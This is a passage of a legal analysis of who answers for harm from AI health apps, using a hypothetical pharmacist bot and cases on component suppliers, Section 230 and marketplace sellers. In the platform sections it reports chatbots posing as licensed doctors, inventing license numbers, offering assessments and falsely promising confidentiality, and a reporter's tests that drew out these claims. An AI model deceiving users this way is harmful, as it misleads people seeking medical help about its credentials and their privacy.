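The developer argues that it sold a general tool with a rule against medical advice without professional review, and that the start-up accepted the rule and then broke it. *Webb* partly supports this argument, because the court gave weight to a buyer's own legal duty to warn its customers. The court approved of an earlier case, *Persons v. Salomon* (1990), in which a maker of ski bindings had taught rental shops to recognize incompatible boots. The maker had no good way to reach individual skiers, so it could leave the warning to the shops.

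There is also a practical case for the developer. If a clear prohibition gave developers no defense, they might refuse all health customers, including careful ones, or read far more private medical conversations to protect themselves. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, says people bear some responsibility for understanding that a machine is not their doctor. Like OpenAI's "not a substitute" argument, hers is weaker when the app is presented as a pharmacist.

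A supplier can't rely on a promise it knows the buyer is breaking. *Webb* holds that a supplier may not ignore known facts that point to a substantial risk that warnings won't reach the consumer. In *Hoffman*, the jury had to consider whether the suppliers had any reason to anticipate negligence at Gotham. The factory was lax about safety, but there was no evidence that the suppliers knew. An API developer is better placed to know what the buyer is doing, because it receives PillGuide's system prompt with every request.

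The developer may say that it never checked how the app was using its model. The *Webb* court judged the supplier's knowledge of its buyer by what a reasonable supplier would have known, so not checking is a weak excuse if checking would have been easy. If only actual knowledge counted, developers would benefit from never checking. How well a developer can detect such apps is a technical question, but a search of system prompts for the word "pharmacist" would have found this one.

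Evidence that the developer did notice would be far more damaging. Suppose its filters flagged PillGuide in March, an employee sent a warning email, the start-up did nothing, and the developer kept charging for every answer until the patient collapsed in September. The usage policy would then help the patient's case, because it shows that the developer understood the danger and had a remedy it didn't use. If the developer had instead suspended the account in March and the start-up had come back under a false name, the developer's defense would be strong. The start-up's promise to repay the developer's losses (an indemnity) wouldn't change either result for the patient, because he never agreed to it.

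OpenAI's rules also suggest that checking customers in advance is possible. OpenAI requires prior approval for services that let third parties reach its models directly, but not for apps merely because they use its models. It can reasonably treat the two differently because there are far fewer such services than apps. It would be harder to justify checking a health app, whose mistakes can put people in hospital, no more than a recipe app.

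A developer's marketing can also undercut its warnings. Tom's Guide reported in *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a place to get medical help when it released GPT-5, even though its terms restricted tailored medical advice. Although a developer can advertise a model's medical skill and still require a professional to check its work, a start-up that had seen the advertising could say it took the restriction for a formality. In *Webb*, there was evidence that a Special Electric salesperson had called crocidolite safer than other asbestos, and the court said this might have made it unreasonable for Special Electric to assume that Johns-Manville understood the danger.

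In the open-weight variant, warning users directly is almost as hard as it was for the toluene suppliers, so a developer that published honest test results on drug questions alongside the model could reasonably claim to have done enough. It would still have trouble showing that it relied on a buyer it had never identified. The published results also might not hold for the fine-tuned version, which only the start-up could have tested.

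## The component supplier rule: when the maker of the underlying model answers for the app

The sophisticated purchaser defense applies only to claims that nobody warned the user. PillGuide's user can also claim that the app was badly designed, and the model developer will reply that it only supplied a component. Under the component supplier rule, the maker of a component is liable for the finished product only if the component was defective or the maker substantially participated in integrating it. The rule can defeat design claims as well as warning claims, so a model developer has more to gain from it than from the other two defenses.

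### Two ways to reach the maker of a part

Under Section 5 of the Restatement's 1998 volume on products, an injured person can hold the maker of a part liable in two ways. One is to show that the part was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The other, which is available even if the part was sound, is to show that its maker participated substantially in building it into the product's design, that the combination made the product defective, and that this defect caused the injury.

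Fischer (2002) cites an old example of a defective component, raw coffee beans contaminated with arsenic. The company that sells the beans is liable for the poisoning even though another business roasts and packs them.

The participation route fits accidents like McArthur Davis's. Davis, a laborer at a Sharp microwave oven factory in Memphis, lost three fingers and half a thumb in a press made by Komatsu. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything broke it. Another company, Orii, had laid out the line to Sharp's specifications and placed a robot in the beam of the last press. The line could therefore run only with that curtain switched off. Davis's expert criticized the line, not the press itself. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 as state law and reported that every court that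 had considered the question had accepted the component rule.

The Tennessee court also adopted the Restatement's examples of substantial participation. A supplier participates if it designs a part specifically for the finished product, helps modify the product to fit the part, or plays a substantial role in choosing the part. Making a part to the buyer's specifications is not enough, and neither is technical advice alone.

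The rule exists because a supplier would otherwise have to inspect products it had no role in developing, which would require experts in every customer's trade. This is a real concern for the maker of a foundation model, since the same model may be used in tutoring software, contract review and video games.

### When another company's product does the harm

Two asbestos cases concern companies that sold non-defective equipment to which somebody else added a dangerous material. Patrick O'Neil served on a Navy aircraft carrier in the 1960s and later died of mesothelioma. Crane had made valves used on the ship, but the asbestos O'Neil breathed came from insulation and replacement parts made by other companies. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm caused by another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially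 to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. Crane was therefore not liable, even though it could have foreseen that the Navy would use asbestos.

The US Supreme Court was more generous to sailors in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a maritime case that does not bind state courts in ordinary injury suits. The manufacturers had shipped pumps, turbines and blowers without the asbestos the equipment needed to run properly. Six justices held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires the added part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realize this.

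PillGuide can't work without a model, so the start-up could not rely on these cases to avoid responsibility for an error that began in the model. The developer's position is closer to Crane's, since its model works without PillGuide's system prompt. It would be closer to that of the manufacturers in *DeVries* if the developer's own guide to building health apps told customers to attach a particular drug database that the developer had reason to know was out of date.

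Another California case could hurt the developer. Flavio Ramos, a foundry worker, developed scarring of the lungs and blamed fumes and dust from materials that several companies had supplied. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that the component rule doesn't protect a supplier if the customer used its product as intended, without making it part of a different finished product, and that use allegedly caused the injury.

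PillGuide's user could argue that a model with a name, a logo and a page of instructions is still essentially the model. The developer would reply that the start-up had made something different, because its prompt quadrupled the error rate in the rerun described earlier. The developer would also say that it never intended this use, because its usage policy forbids unreviewed medical advice. The user's argument is stronger against an app like the longevity doctor, whose builder seems to have added very little, than against one with its own databases and dose calculators.

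### DuPont's Teflon in Vitek's jaw implants

The closest precedent for a general-purpose supplier with a small medical customer is a set of lawsuits over Teflon. In the 1980s, surgeons treated damaged jaw joints with an implant from Vitek, a Texas company. Vitek bonded a thin Teflon film to Proplast, a spongy material it made from Teflon resin. The film wore into particles, and the body's reaction to them eroded the surrounding bone. An FDA notice, *News 10/02/1991* (1991), reports that at least 26,000 of the implants went to doctors and hospitals. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had made the film and the resin.

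DuPont had known for two decades that its customer wanted to put Teflon to medical use. Charles Homsy, the founder of Vitek, was a chemical engineer who worked at DuPont until 1966 and failed to interest the company in medical uses of the material. According to the Oregon Court of Appeals' opinion in *Hoyt v. Vitek, Inc* (1995), he ordered 60 pounds of Teflon resin in 1967 while working at a Houston hospital. DuPont replied that Teflon "is not made for medical use" and cited studies of severe reactions to implants, including a British surgeon's warning about Teflon that wears down. It agreed to sell only if the hospital accepted full responsibility, and the hospital signed. Homsy answered that he knew the studies and that they gave an unfair picture of the material.

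DuPont repeated its position to Vitek in 1977 and had Homsy promise in writing to follow FDA rules. In 1982, two FDA expert panels concluded that long-term trials had established Proplast's safety, and Vitek began selling the preshaped jaw implant the following year. DuPont refused further orders in November 1989, citing the lawsuits. The FDA ordered the implants off the market in January 1991.

DuPont won nearly all the cases. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for it in about 280 of them in a single decision, *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996). The patients argued that DuPont should have designed its film for a use it could foresee. The judges held that foreseeability was irrelevant, because the film had many safe uses and Vitek alone had chosen to use it in jaw implants. They added that changing the film's design would have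 made it a different material. They also thought it unfair to make DuPont insure the whole device, because each implant sold for at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of Teflon.

The Oregon judges also said that DuPont's awareness of a danger would not make it strictly liable without some influence over Vitek's design. The two companies had been close. They discussed a partnership in 1985, but DuPont turned it down early the next year after its staff warned that the liability might be too great for a company with more money than Vitek. In *Anguiano v. EI DuPont De Nemours and Co., Inc* (1992), a judge in the US District Court for the District of Arizona found that DuPont had knowingly let Vitek use its name and trademark in advertising since 1984 at the latest, but still ruled for DuPont. DuPont is now stricter about the use of its name. In a caution on medical uses, DuPont (2022)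 tells customers not to connect its name with an implant and to rely on doctors, the device's seller and the FDA instead.

One patient, Judy Hoyt of Oregon, did win at trial. The Gray Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported that she was awarded $468,000 for DuPont's failure to warn. DuPont planned to appeal, but the case was dismissed in 1995 before the appeals court ruled.

A dissenting judge in the Eighth Circuit thought a jury should have heard the patients' claims, citing evidence that DuPont knew Teflon could break up in a load-bearing joint whatever the implant's design. Holding a supplier responsible for what it already knows does not force it to research every customer's product, the burden that most worried the majority. The Oregon judges were less convinced that DuPont knew, because the early studies concerned pure Teflon in hips and the FDA's experts had since approved Vitek's material.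 But the judges examined that evidence when considering the negligence claim, so a supplier's knowledge could still matter in Oregon.

### Why Congress protected the suppliers

Suppliers could win in court and still spend heavily on their defense. *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998), the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, cites a DuPont lawyer's account that the company had spent several million dollars defending 651 suits in 41 states over less than $100 worth of Teflon. Medical implants used only 0.3% as much Teflon fiber as the rest of the market, so suppliers had little reason to keep selling to implant makers. DuPont had stopped selling Teflon and other materials to makers of permanent implants, and the committee feared that patients would lose access to lifesaving devices.

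The Act, which became law in August 1998, shields suppliers of materials and parts for implants unless they also made or sold the implant, or delivered something that did not meet the agreed specifications. A supplier can ask for dismissal before the costly exchange of evidence. Once the case against the manufacturer is over, a court can bring a dismissed supplier back if the supplier's negligence was a cause of the harm and the patient is unlikely to collect in full from the others. Congress wrote in its findings, now in the US Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, that the protections do not cover negligent suppliers.

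The Act applies only to implants, so a model developer cannot use it. Congress might pass a similar law if lawsuits drove developers away from health customers. Injured patients could then go uncompensated when the finished product's maker has no money. The committee wrote that Vitek's bankruptcy gave Teflon's supplier no new duty to the people Vitek had injured. The start-up behind PillGuide could also go bankrupt.

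### How far a model resembles Teflon

PillGuide's developer would compare itself to DuPont, since it too sold a general-purpose product and cautioned a small customer about medical use.

The comparison with Teflon is weakest on the nature of the material. Teflon behaved in the jaw as it does in a frying pan, and was the wrong material to put there. The model in PillGuide was supposed to answer a question correctly, and it answered wrongly. That answer was false before anybody relied on it, though the developer can argue that the danger came from the setting, because a wrong sentence does little harm in most settings, such as a draft that a pharmacist will check. Under the Restatement's comments, a basic raw material such as sand cannot be defectively designed, but a trained model is the product of many design choices.

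A developer would also struggle to argue that a safer model would have been a different product. Developers replace their models every few months, and one with better training on drug interactions would draft contracts just as well. To show that the model itself was defective, the user would therefore look for a reasonable alternative design, such as a similarly priced model from a competitor that missed the interaction once in 100 runs instead of three times. A court might still hesitate to call a general model defective for a weakness in one subject among thousands.

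The start-up behind PillGuide also contributed less to its product than Vitek did. Vitek had a patented eight-step process for making Proplast and ran its own clinical studies, so the judges could assume that it understood the implant better than DuPont did. The start-up wrote a prompt, and PillGuide's answers come almost entirely from the model. The start-up knows little about why they are wrong. A comment to section 5 says that a supplier need not warn a sophisticated buyer that a part is unsuitable for the buyer's special purpose. It leaves open what happens when the buyer lacks expertise and the supplier knows both the risk and the buyer's ignorance of it. For a supplier who sells to someone likely to use the part dangerously, the comment refers to the law of negligent entrustment, under which a person can be liable for lending a car to a known drunk driver.

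DuPont's warnings were also better than most usage policies. DuPont cited specific studies, received a detailed reply from an expert and got signatures. The FDA's panels then reviewed the material. No regulator reviewed PillGuide, and the start-up probably accepted the developer's terms by ticking a box.

Like an API developer, DuPont was a continuing supplier. It sold Teflon to Homsy and Vitek for more than 20 years and could stop whenever it liked, as it did in 1989. But stopping shipments did nothing for people who already had the implants, while an API developer that closes PillGuide's account prevents the next wrong answer. The developer also runs the model at the moment of the injury. Product law usually judges a product by its condition when it left the seller's hands, but a hosted model never leaves them. This control doesn't by itself amount to participation under section 5, because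 running a model is not the same as designing the app. It is more useful to the user in a negligence claim.

### Google's part in Character.AI

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, is the leading decision on how the component supplier rule applies to a foundation model. Character.AI's founders had worked on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google declined to release to the public, before leaving Google in 2021 to start their own company. Garcia sued Google as a component maker, and Google responded that the app contained none of its proprietary components.

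Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida separated two versions of Garcia's claim. If Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, Google had not supplied a component. Conway compared this with *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), in which a maker of generic drugs had copied another company's label and the court refused to treat the label as a component. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and Conway allowed that version of the claim to proceed.

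Conway relied on Google's cloud services in addressing whether it had substantially participated. Garcia alleged that Character.AI would not have been a product without Google's specialized chips, and that building and maintaining the app required access to Google's infrastructure. Conway contrasted this with *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), in which a seat maker had designed car seats together with Saturn. The court in that case found no substantial participation because most components are meant to work inside a finished product. Garcia completed her claim by alleging that the model's humanlike manner made the app defective and caused her son's death.

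The cloud reasoning is hard to square with the Restatement. Rented chips can make a chatbot possible without influencing what it says, and the Restatement excludes technical services alone. Joint design work, as in *Bearint*, looks much more like taking part in the design. The alleged contribution of technology supports the ruling better. Goldman, a law professor, warns in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling could make any model maker strictly liable for other companies' products. Developers would then keep their models for their own apps, and the industry would become more concentrated.

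Goldman's fear goes further than the decision, which concerned a former employer with unusually close ties to its customer. Congress acted in 1998 on the economic worry that suppliers would leave the market, but that worry is weaker for AI. DuPont could abandon implants and lose almost nothing, while the large model developers want health users and sell health products themselves. They might instead shut out the small apps that compete with them.

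Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge and substantial assistance, so a company that only should have known is not liable. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of LaMDA. Conway distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for an Islamic State attack because they had offered the group the same services as everyone else. Google offered its cloud services only to sophisticated customers and allegedly adapted them to Character.AI's needs. As Goldman points out, the judge could not yet consider what either company had done about the dangers since 2021. The case settled before any court could do so.

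For PillGuide, the developer's exposure would depend on how much it did beyond selling access.

| What the developer did | Likely position under section 5 |
|---|---|
| Published research that the start-up copied | Supplied no component |
| Sold standard API access with general documentation | Supplied a component but did not participate |
| Answered a technical support question | Probably did not participate |
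| Advised the start-up on which model to use for drug questions | May have participated |
| Wrote the pharmacist prompt, or built a custom model for the app | Participated |

In the second row, the user would have to rely on the defective-component route. An aiding-and-abetting claim would probably fail as well. The developer would have the necessary knowledge if its filters had flagged PillGuide months earlier, but a standard API open to anyone with a payment card resembles Twitter's service more than Google's. That knowledge would be much more useful in an ordinary negligence claim.

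### Whether a system prompt changes the product

A developer can also argue that the start-up altered its model. Under the Restatement's second edition, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change" from the condition in which it was sold. States disagree about whether the seller is still liable when the change was predictable.

New York law is the most favorable to manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and an operator caught his hand inside. The state's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for a change that disabled a key safety feature, even if the change was foreseeable. The court narrowed that protection in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after a grocery worker lost his hand in a meat grinder whose guard someone had removed. It held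 that a manufacturer in Hobart's position may still have to warn people about the danger of using the machine without its guard.

In California, by contrast, the standard jury instruction gives the manufacturer a complete defense only if the misuse or modification was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Under New Mexico's instruction on component parts, published by NMOneSource, a substantial change relieves a supplier of liability only if the change was a cause of the harm.

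The answer for PillGuide depends on what its prompt contains. Telling a model to take on a role is an intended use of the system prompt, since developers train their models to follow such instructions. Using that role to give patients unreviewed medical advice breaks the developer's usage policy, so it is a misuse, but hardly an extraordinary one, because developers wrote those policies expecting customers to try it. In California the developer would struggle to use the prompt as a complete defense, though a jury could still give the start-up the larger share of the blame.

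A prompt that instructed the model to leave out safety warnings would be much closer to cutting a hole in the gate. If the model normally told people to check drug combinations with a pharmacist and the start-up suppressed that advice, a New York developer would have a strong defense to the design claim. The user could still rely on *Liriano* to argue that the developer could have warned customers how much the advice mattered, or found another way to show it to the user. Komatsu's press raises the same difficulty, because Komatsu had fitted it with a working light curtain that the finished line could not use.

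New Mexico's approach makes it useful to rerun the user's question on the model without the start-up's prompt. If the bare model would have made the same error, the prompt did not cause his injury, and the start-up's change would not relieve the model's developer of responsibility.

### Fine-tuned and downloaded models

Vitek's implant contained Teflon as both resin and film. To make Proplast, Vitek put the resin through its eight-step process and added other ingredients, and the Arizona judge treated the result as a new material. Vitek bonded the film to the Proplast without processing the film further. The plaintiff in the Oregon appeal therefore argued that the film deserved separate treatment. The judges agreed that the difference could affect whether the material had changed substantially, but they did not need to decide because DuPont won under the component rule either way.

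Adding a system prompt is like the lamination because it leaves the underlying model unchanged, while fine-tuning is like making Proplast because it changes the model itself. A developer therefore has a stronger argument that the product was substantially changed when the app uses a fine-tuned model, but fine-tuning does not automatically count as substantial change. A few hundred examples that teach a model a friendlier tone may leave its knowledge of verapamil unchanged, and the developer would then still be responsible for a fault that was already in the original.

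Some developers also offer fine-tuning through their own API. The start-up supplies the examples and the developer's computers do the training. If the process is automatic and every customer gets the same service, the developer is probably only providing technical help. If the developer's engineers choose the examples or adjust the model until it performs well as a pharmacist, they have helped design the app.

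In the open-weight variant, the company that trained the model looks most like DuPont. It had no part in the app's design, so the user would have to show that the original model was defective. Rerunning the original and fine-tuned models should give good evidence of whether it was. If the original warns about Paxlovid and verapamil 97 times in 100 and the fine-tuned version only 60 times, the start-up's training caused most of the failures.

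Conway's remarks on public technology are unlikely to help the company much, however. She was discussing the use of similar technology that Google had disclosed, whereas a start-up that downloads a model's files uses the component itself, much as Vitek used the actual film. Ramakrishnan raises the separate question of whether giving the files away counts as commercial distribution, which product liability requires.

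### Who should answer for a modified model

In the journal article *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila draws on these supplier cases and proposes that courts consider the companies' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context in which the system is deployed, whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk, and how far each company participated in the harmful outcome.

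Applied to PillGuide, most of these factors point to the start-up. It chose to serve patients directly, wrote the prompt and could have added a database check for an assumed $40,000 a year. Expertise is divided, since the developer knows the model and the start-up knows neither the model nor medicine very well. Foreseeability counts more against an API developer than against a company that published its model's weights. The Eighth Circuit held that foreseeability was irrelevant to a component supplier's liability, so giving it weight would change the law in many courts, not just apply it to a new technology. The list also doesn't specify how to weigh the factors against one another, which would leave much to the jury.

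Botero Arcila's policy report with the same main title is more definite. It proposes that companies along the chain share responsibility when a claimant can show fault, and that the law ease the claimant's burden of proof and improve access to evidence. Courts and regulators would apply stricter liability in some cases. Better access to evidence would help PillGuide's user more than a new theory of components, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

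California lawmakers tried to draw a firmer line for modified models in SB 1047, a 2024 bill about catastrophic harms that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have kept the original developer of a very large model responsible for fine-tuned copies unless the fine-tuning used an enormous amount of computing power and cost more than $10 million. Supporters wanted the companies with the most money and knowledge to build in safeguards that would survive modification. Critics said developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they had to answer for other people's changes.

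A spending threshold for shifting responsibility to the start-up would work badly for health apps. A start-up could spend a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning and badly damage a model's answers about medicines, and the original developer would remain responsible for errors it had not made. Another could spend millions on changing how the model talks to patients, leave its answers about medicines untouched, and become responsible for errors it had inherited. Testing the original and modified models on the same drug questions would divide responsibility more fairly, if the law required the start-up to keep both.

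## Platforms that host or distribute health bots

PillGuide's user found the app in a bot store run by a third company, which did not train the model or write the prompt. The store's responsibility depends on what it does, and "platform" can mean four different kinds of business.

On a site like Character.AI, users write a short description of a character and the company's model writes its replies. A bot store run by a model developer, such as OpenAI's GPT Store, works similarly, but builders can also attach documents and the underlying model is a general assistant. App stores such as Apple's and Google's distribute finished apps, which send users' questions to the builder's servers. A cloud host rents out the machines that run an app or an open-weight model.

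| Platform | What it sees | What it promotes | What it earns | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot site with its own model | Descriptions, instructions, conversations | Characters, through search and recommendations | Subscriptions, advertising | Any character, and the behavior itself by changing the model |
| Model developer's bot store | Instructions, attached files, conversations | Bots, through search and featured lists | Mostly subscriptions to its chatbot | Any bot |
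| App store | The app, its listing, reviews and complaints | Apps, through search, charts and advertising | A share of purchases, traditionally 15% to 30% | The listing, but not the builder's website |
| Cloud host | The customer's account, payments and computing use | Usually nothing | Rent | The customer's servers |

The store that lists PillGuide most resembles an app store, because the start-up, not the store, sends questions to the model. The store could have read the words "clinical pharmacist" in the listing, but it never saw the question about Paxlovid.

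### Pennsylvania's suit over Emilie

Pennsylvania has sued Character Technologies, whose site, Character.AI, hosts bots and has its own model. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

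The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could judge whether medication might help, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a Pennsylvania license, number PS306189, which is not a valid medical license number in the state. By April 17, 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

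The department filed the complaint on May 1 on behalf of the State Board of Medicine. The complaint relies on section 422.38 of Pennsylvania's statutes, part of the Medical Practice Act, which prohibits practicing or offering to practice medicine without a license. A court can stop the conduct without proof that it injured anyone. Users have created more than 18 million characters on the site, and Emilie appears to be one of them, but the state accuses the company itself of practicing medicine by "allowing" a character to pose as a licensed doctor. Pennsylvania wants a preliminary injunction and a cease-and-desist order. The state does not ask for money, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

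Character Technologies responds that its characters are fictional, that people use them for role-play and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to Dechert, another law firm, the company argues that users who know a conversation is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. That would be a serious obstacle for an injured user, who has to show that he acted on the advice, but it matters less against the state, which doesn't have to show that anyone was injured. The company's better argument is that an actor who plays a doctor isn't practicing medicine, though an actor doesn't usually ask audience members about their symptoms and offer an assessment.

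The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits but generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its health and safety laws, so Pennsylvania should be able to continue its case. No ruling appears to have been published as of early December.

Character.AI's bankruptcy may change who runs Emilie before a court decides whether Emilie is lawful. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes a notice that dozens of state attorneys general filed two days after the company's bankruptcy petition. They want any buyer to remove characters that claim to be doctors, therapists or attorneys. The notice reserves the states' right to object to a sale but does not bind a buyer. Character.AI announced in December that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval,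 and that the service would keep running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*).

The states also cited a test by two consumer groups, which is described in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). A Character.AI bot posing as a therapist promised a tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me". The company was storing those conversations, and it later offered users' conversations for sale in the bankruptcy. A user-made character had made a false promise about how the platform would behave.

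Kentucky sued the company and its two founders in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. The case is mainly about children. According to State AG Report's summary, the complaint alleges that the platform exposed them to sexual content, violence and self-harm, lacked effective age checks and filters, and misled parents about the risks. Kentucky wants civil penalties, the company's gains from the alleged conduct, and changes to how the company operates. These allegations concern the company's own decisions more than any one character's words, so the company can less easily blame the users who wrote the characters.

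### The same test on other sites

Bots on platforms other than Character.AI have also posed as licensed doctors. A month after Pennsylvania sued, a reporter for the news organization Spotlight PA tried ten popular companion and role-playing bots, picking a ready-made doctor character or writing a description that would produce one. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reports that bots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers when asked. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made Talkie character with a listed audience of more than 37,000, suggested that the reporter's symptoms could come from depression and gave its license number as 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

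The reporter set out to get the claim, so the test can't show how often ordinary users see it. In Replika, the bot first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a license number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who does that knows the doctor persona came from their own instruction. Dr. Jenna is more worrying because it is already presented as a doctor when users find it.

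The comparison with the three general chatbots suggests that a platform can prevent the claim, at least in short conversations. Kindroid told Spotlight PA that a model playing a physician invents a license number "the same way it would invent a fictional case citation". That is probably accurate, but it is unhelpful to any company that wants to argue that its users wrote the bot's answers.

### Whether the platform or the user wrote the answer

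Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Congress was reacting to a New York ruling, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), that had exposed an online service to a libel claim partly because it screened its message boards. Section 230 also protects good-faith removal of objectionable material, so a platform can check some bots without becoming responsible for all of them.

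Section 230 gives platforms very broad immunity. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone posted fake advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, and he received death threats. A federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even though Zeran had told it about the posts. If Section 230 covers a health bot's answers, a platform could ignore repeated complaints about PillGuide and still not be liable to the injured user.

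The immunity does not cover content that the service helped to create. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website required people looking for housing to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then used the answers to match them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the site had helped develop that potentially discriminatory content. The site remained immune for what people wrote in an open comments box.

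The same distinction applies to Emilie. A user apparently wrote the description "Doctor of psychiatry," and Character Technologies could claim immunity for displaying it. But no user seems to have written the license number, PS306189. The company's model made it up when the investigator asked whether Emilie had a license. If the user had put the number in the description and the model had repeated it, the company would have a much stronger claim to immunity.

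Platforms that claim immunity under Section 230 can point to *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Google's search results had run together text from two court cases, so that the plaintiff's name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child". The Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune. A platform could argue that its model likewise only processes what users supply. But Google had shortened other people's text, while a language model composes new sentences. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that generating content goes beyond what Section 230 protects, though the Court decided the case on other grounds. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. Neither view binds a court, and no appeals court appears to have settled the question.

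Section 230 would protect PillGuide's store much better than the model developer or the start-up. The store did not run the model, so the Paxlovid answer was someone else's content. A cloud host could make the same argument. An ordinary host would also lack the close dealings with its customer that allowed the aiding-and-abetting claim against Google to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

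Promoting a bot could weaken the store's claim to Section 230 immunity. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a choking challenge. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held that the immunity did not apply because the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. It suggested that the result might differ if she had found the video by searching. Other appeals courts have held that the immunity covers recommendations. Under the Third Circuit's rule, the store would be more exposed to liability if it had recommended PillGuide to people with high blood pressure than if the user had found it by searching for "drug interactions".

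A platform may also lose some legal protection if it processes payments. In 2022 a federal judge in California held that Section 230 protected Apple, Google and Meta for hosting casino-style games, but not for processing players' payments in them. That distinction would do little to help PillGuide's user if the app was free.

### Whether a store is a seller

If the store lost its immunity, the user would still need a claim against it. For strict product liability, he would have to show that the store sold or distributed PillGuide as a product. The closest precedents concern Amazon, which lists goods from millions of outside vendors.

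Heather Oberdorf bought a dog collar on Amazon from an outside vendor. When her dog lunged, the collar's ring broke and the leash sprang back, blinding her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find the vendor afterwards. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), a Third Circuit panel applied four questions from Pennsylvania law: whether the injured person could sue anyone else in the chain of sale, whether liability would encourage safety, whether the business could keep out defective goods better than its customers could, and whether it could spread the cost of injuries. The panel held, two to one, that Amazon was a seller. The full court then set the decision aside and asked Pennsylvania's highest court for guidance, but the case settled before that court answered.

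In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded and badly burned Angela Bolger. The listed seller, "E-Life", was a name used by a Hong Kong company, but Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it in its own packaging. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), another California appeals court extended this to a hoverboard that Amazon never stored or shipped. *Loomis* helps PillGuide's user more, because a bot store doesn't warehouse or ship products either.

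Other states' top courts have ruled for Amazon. Logan Stiner, an 18-year-old in Ohio, died after taking caffeine powder that a friend had bought from a vendor on Amazon. In *Stiner v. Amazon* (2020), the Ohio Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a supplier because it lacked enough control over the powder. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler had swallowed a battery from a remote control that Amazon stored and shipped. The Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a seller because it never held title to the remote.

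PillGuide's store would almost certainly win under the Texas test, since it never owns the apps it lists. Under the four *Oberdorf* questions, the result depends on the facts. The user can sue the start-up and perhaps the model developer, so he needs the store less than Oberdorf needed Amazon, unless the start-up disappears. The second and third questions favor the user, because a store can test a pharmacist app in an afternoon and most patients don't know how to. A store that charges commission can spread the cost of injuries more easily than one that lists free bots.

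The *Oberdorf* panel also held that Section 230 immunity barred claims that Amazon should have added or edited warnings on the listing, but not the claim that it had sold a defective collar. PillGuide's user should therefore claim that the store distributed an unsafe app, rather than that it failed to correct the app's description.

### Controls a platform could reasonably run

The Pennsylvania investigator found Emilie with a one-word search, and a platform could run the same search every night. Spending five minutes reviewing each of Character.AI's 18 million characters would take 1.5 million hours. But if one character in 500 had "doctor", "pharmacist", "therapist" or a similar term in its name or description, reviewing those 36,000 would take 3,000 hours and cost $150,000 at $50 an hour. Reviewers could leave up the harmless ones, such as characters from hospital dramas.

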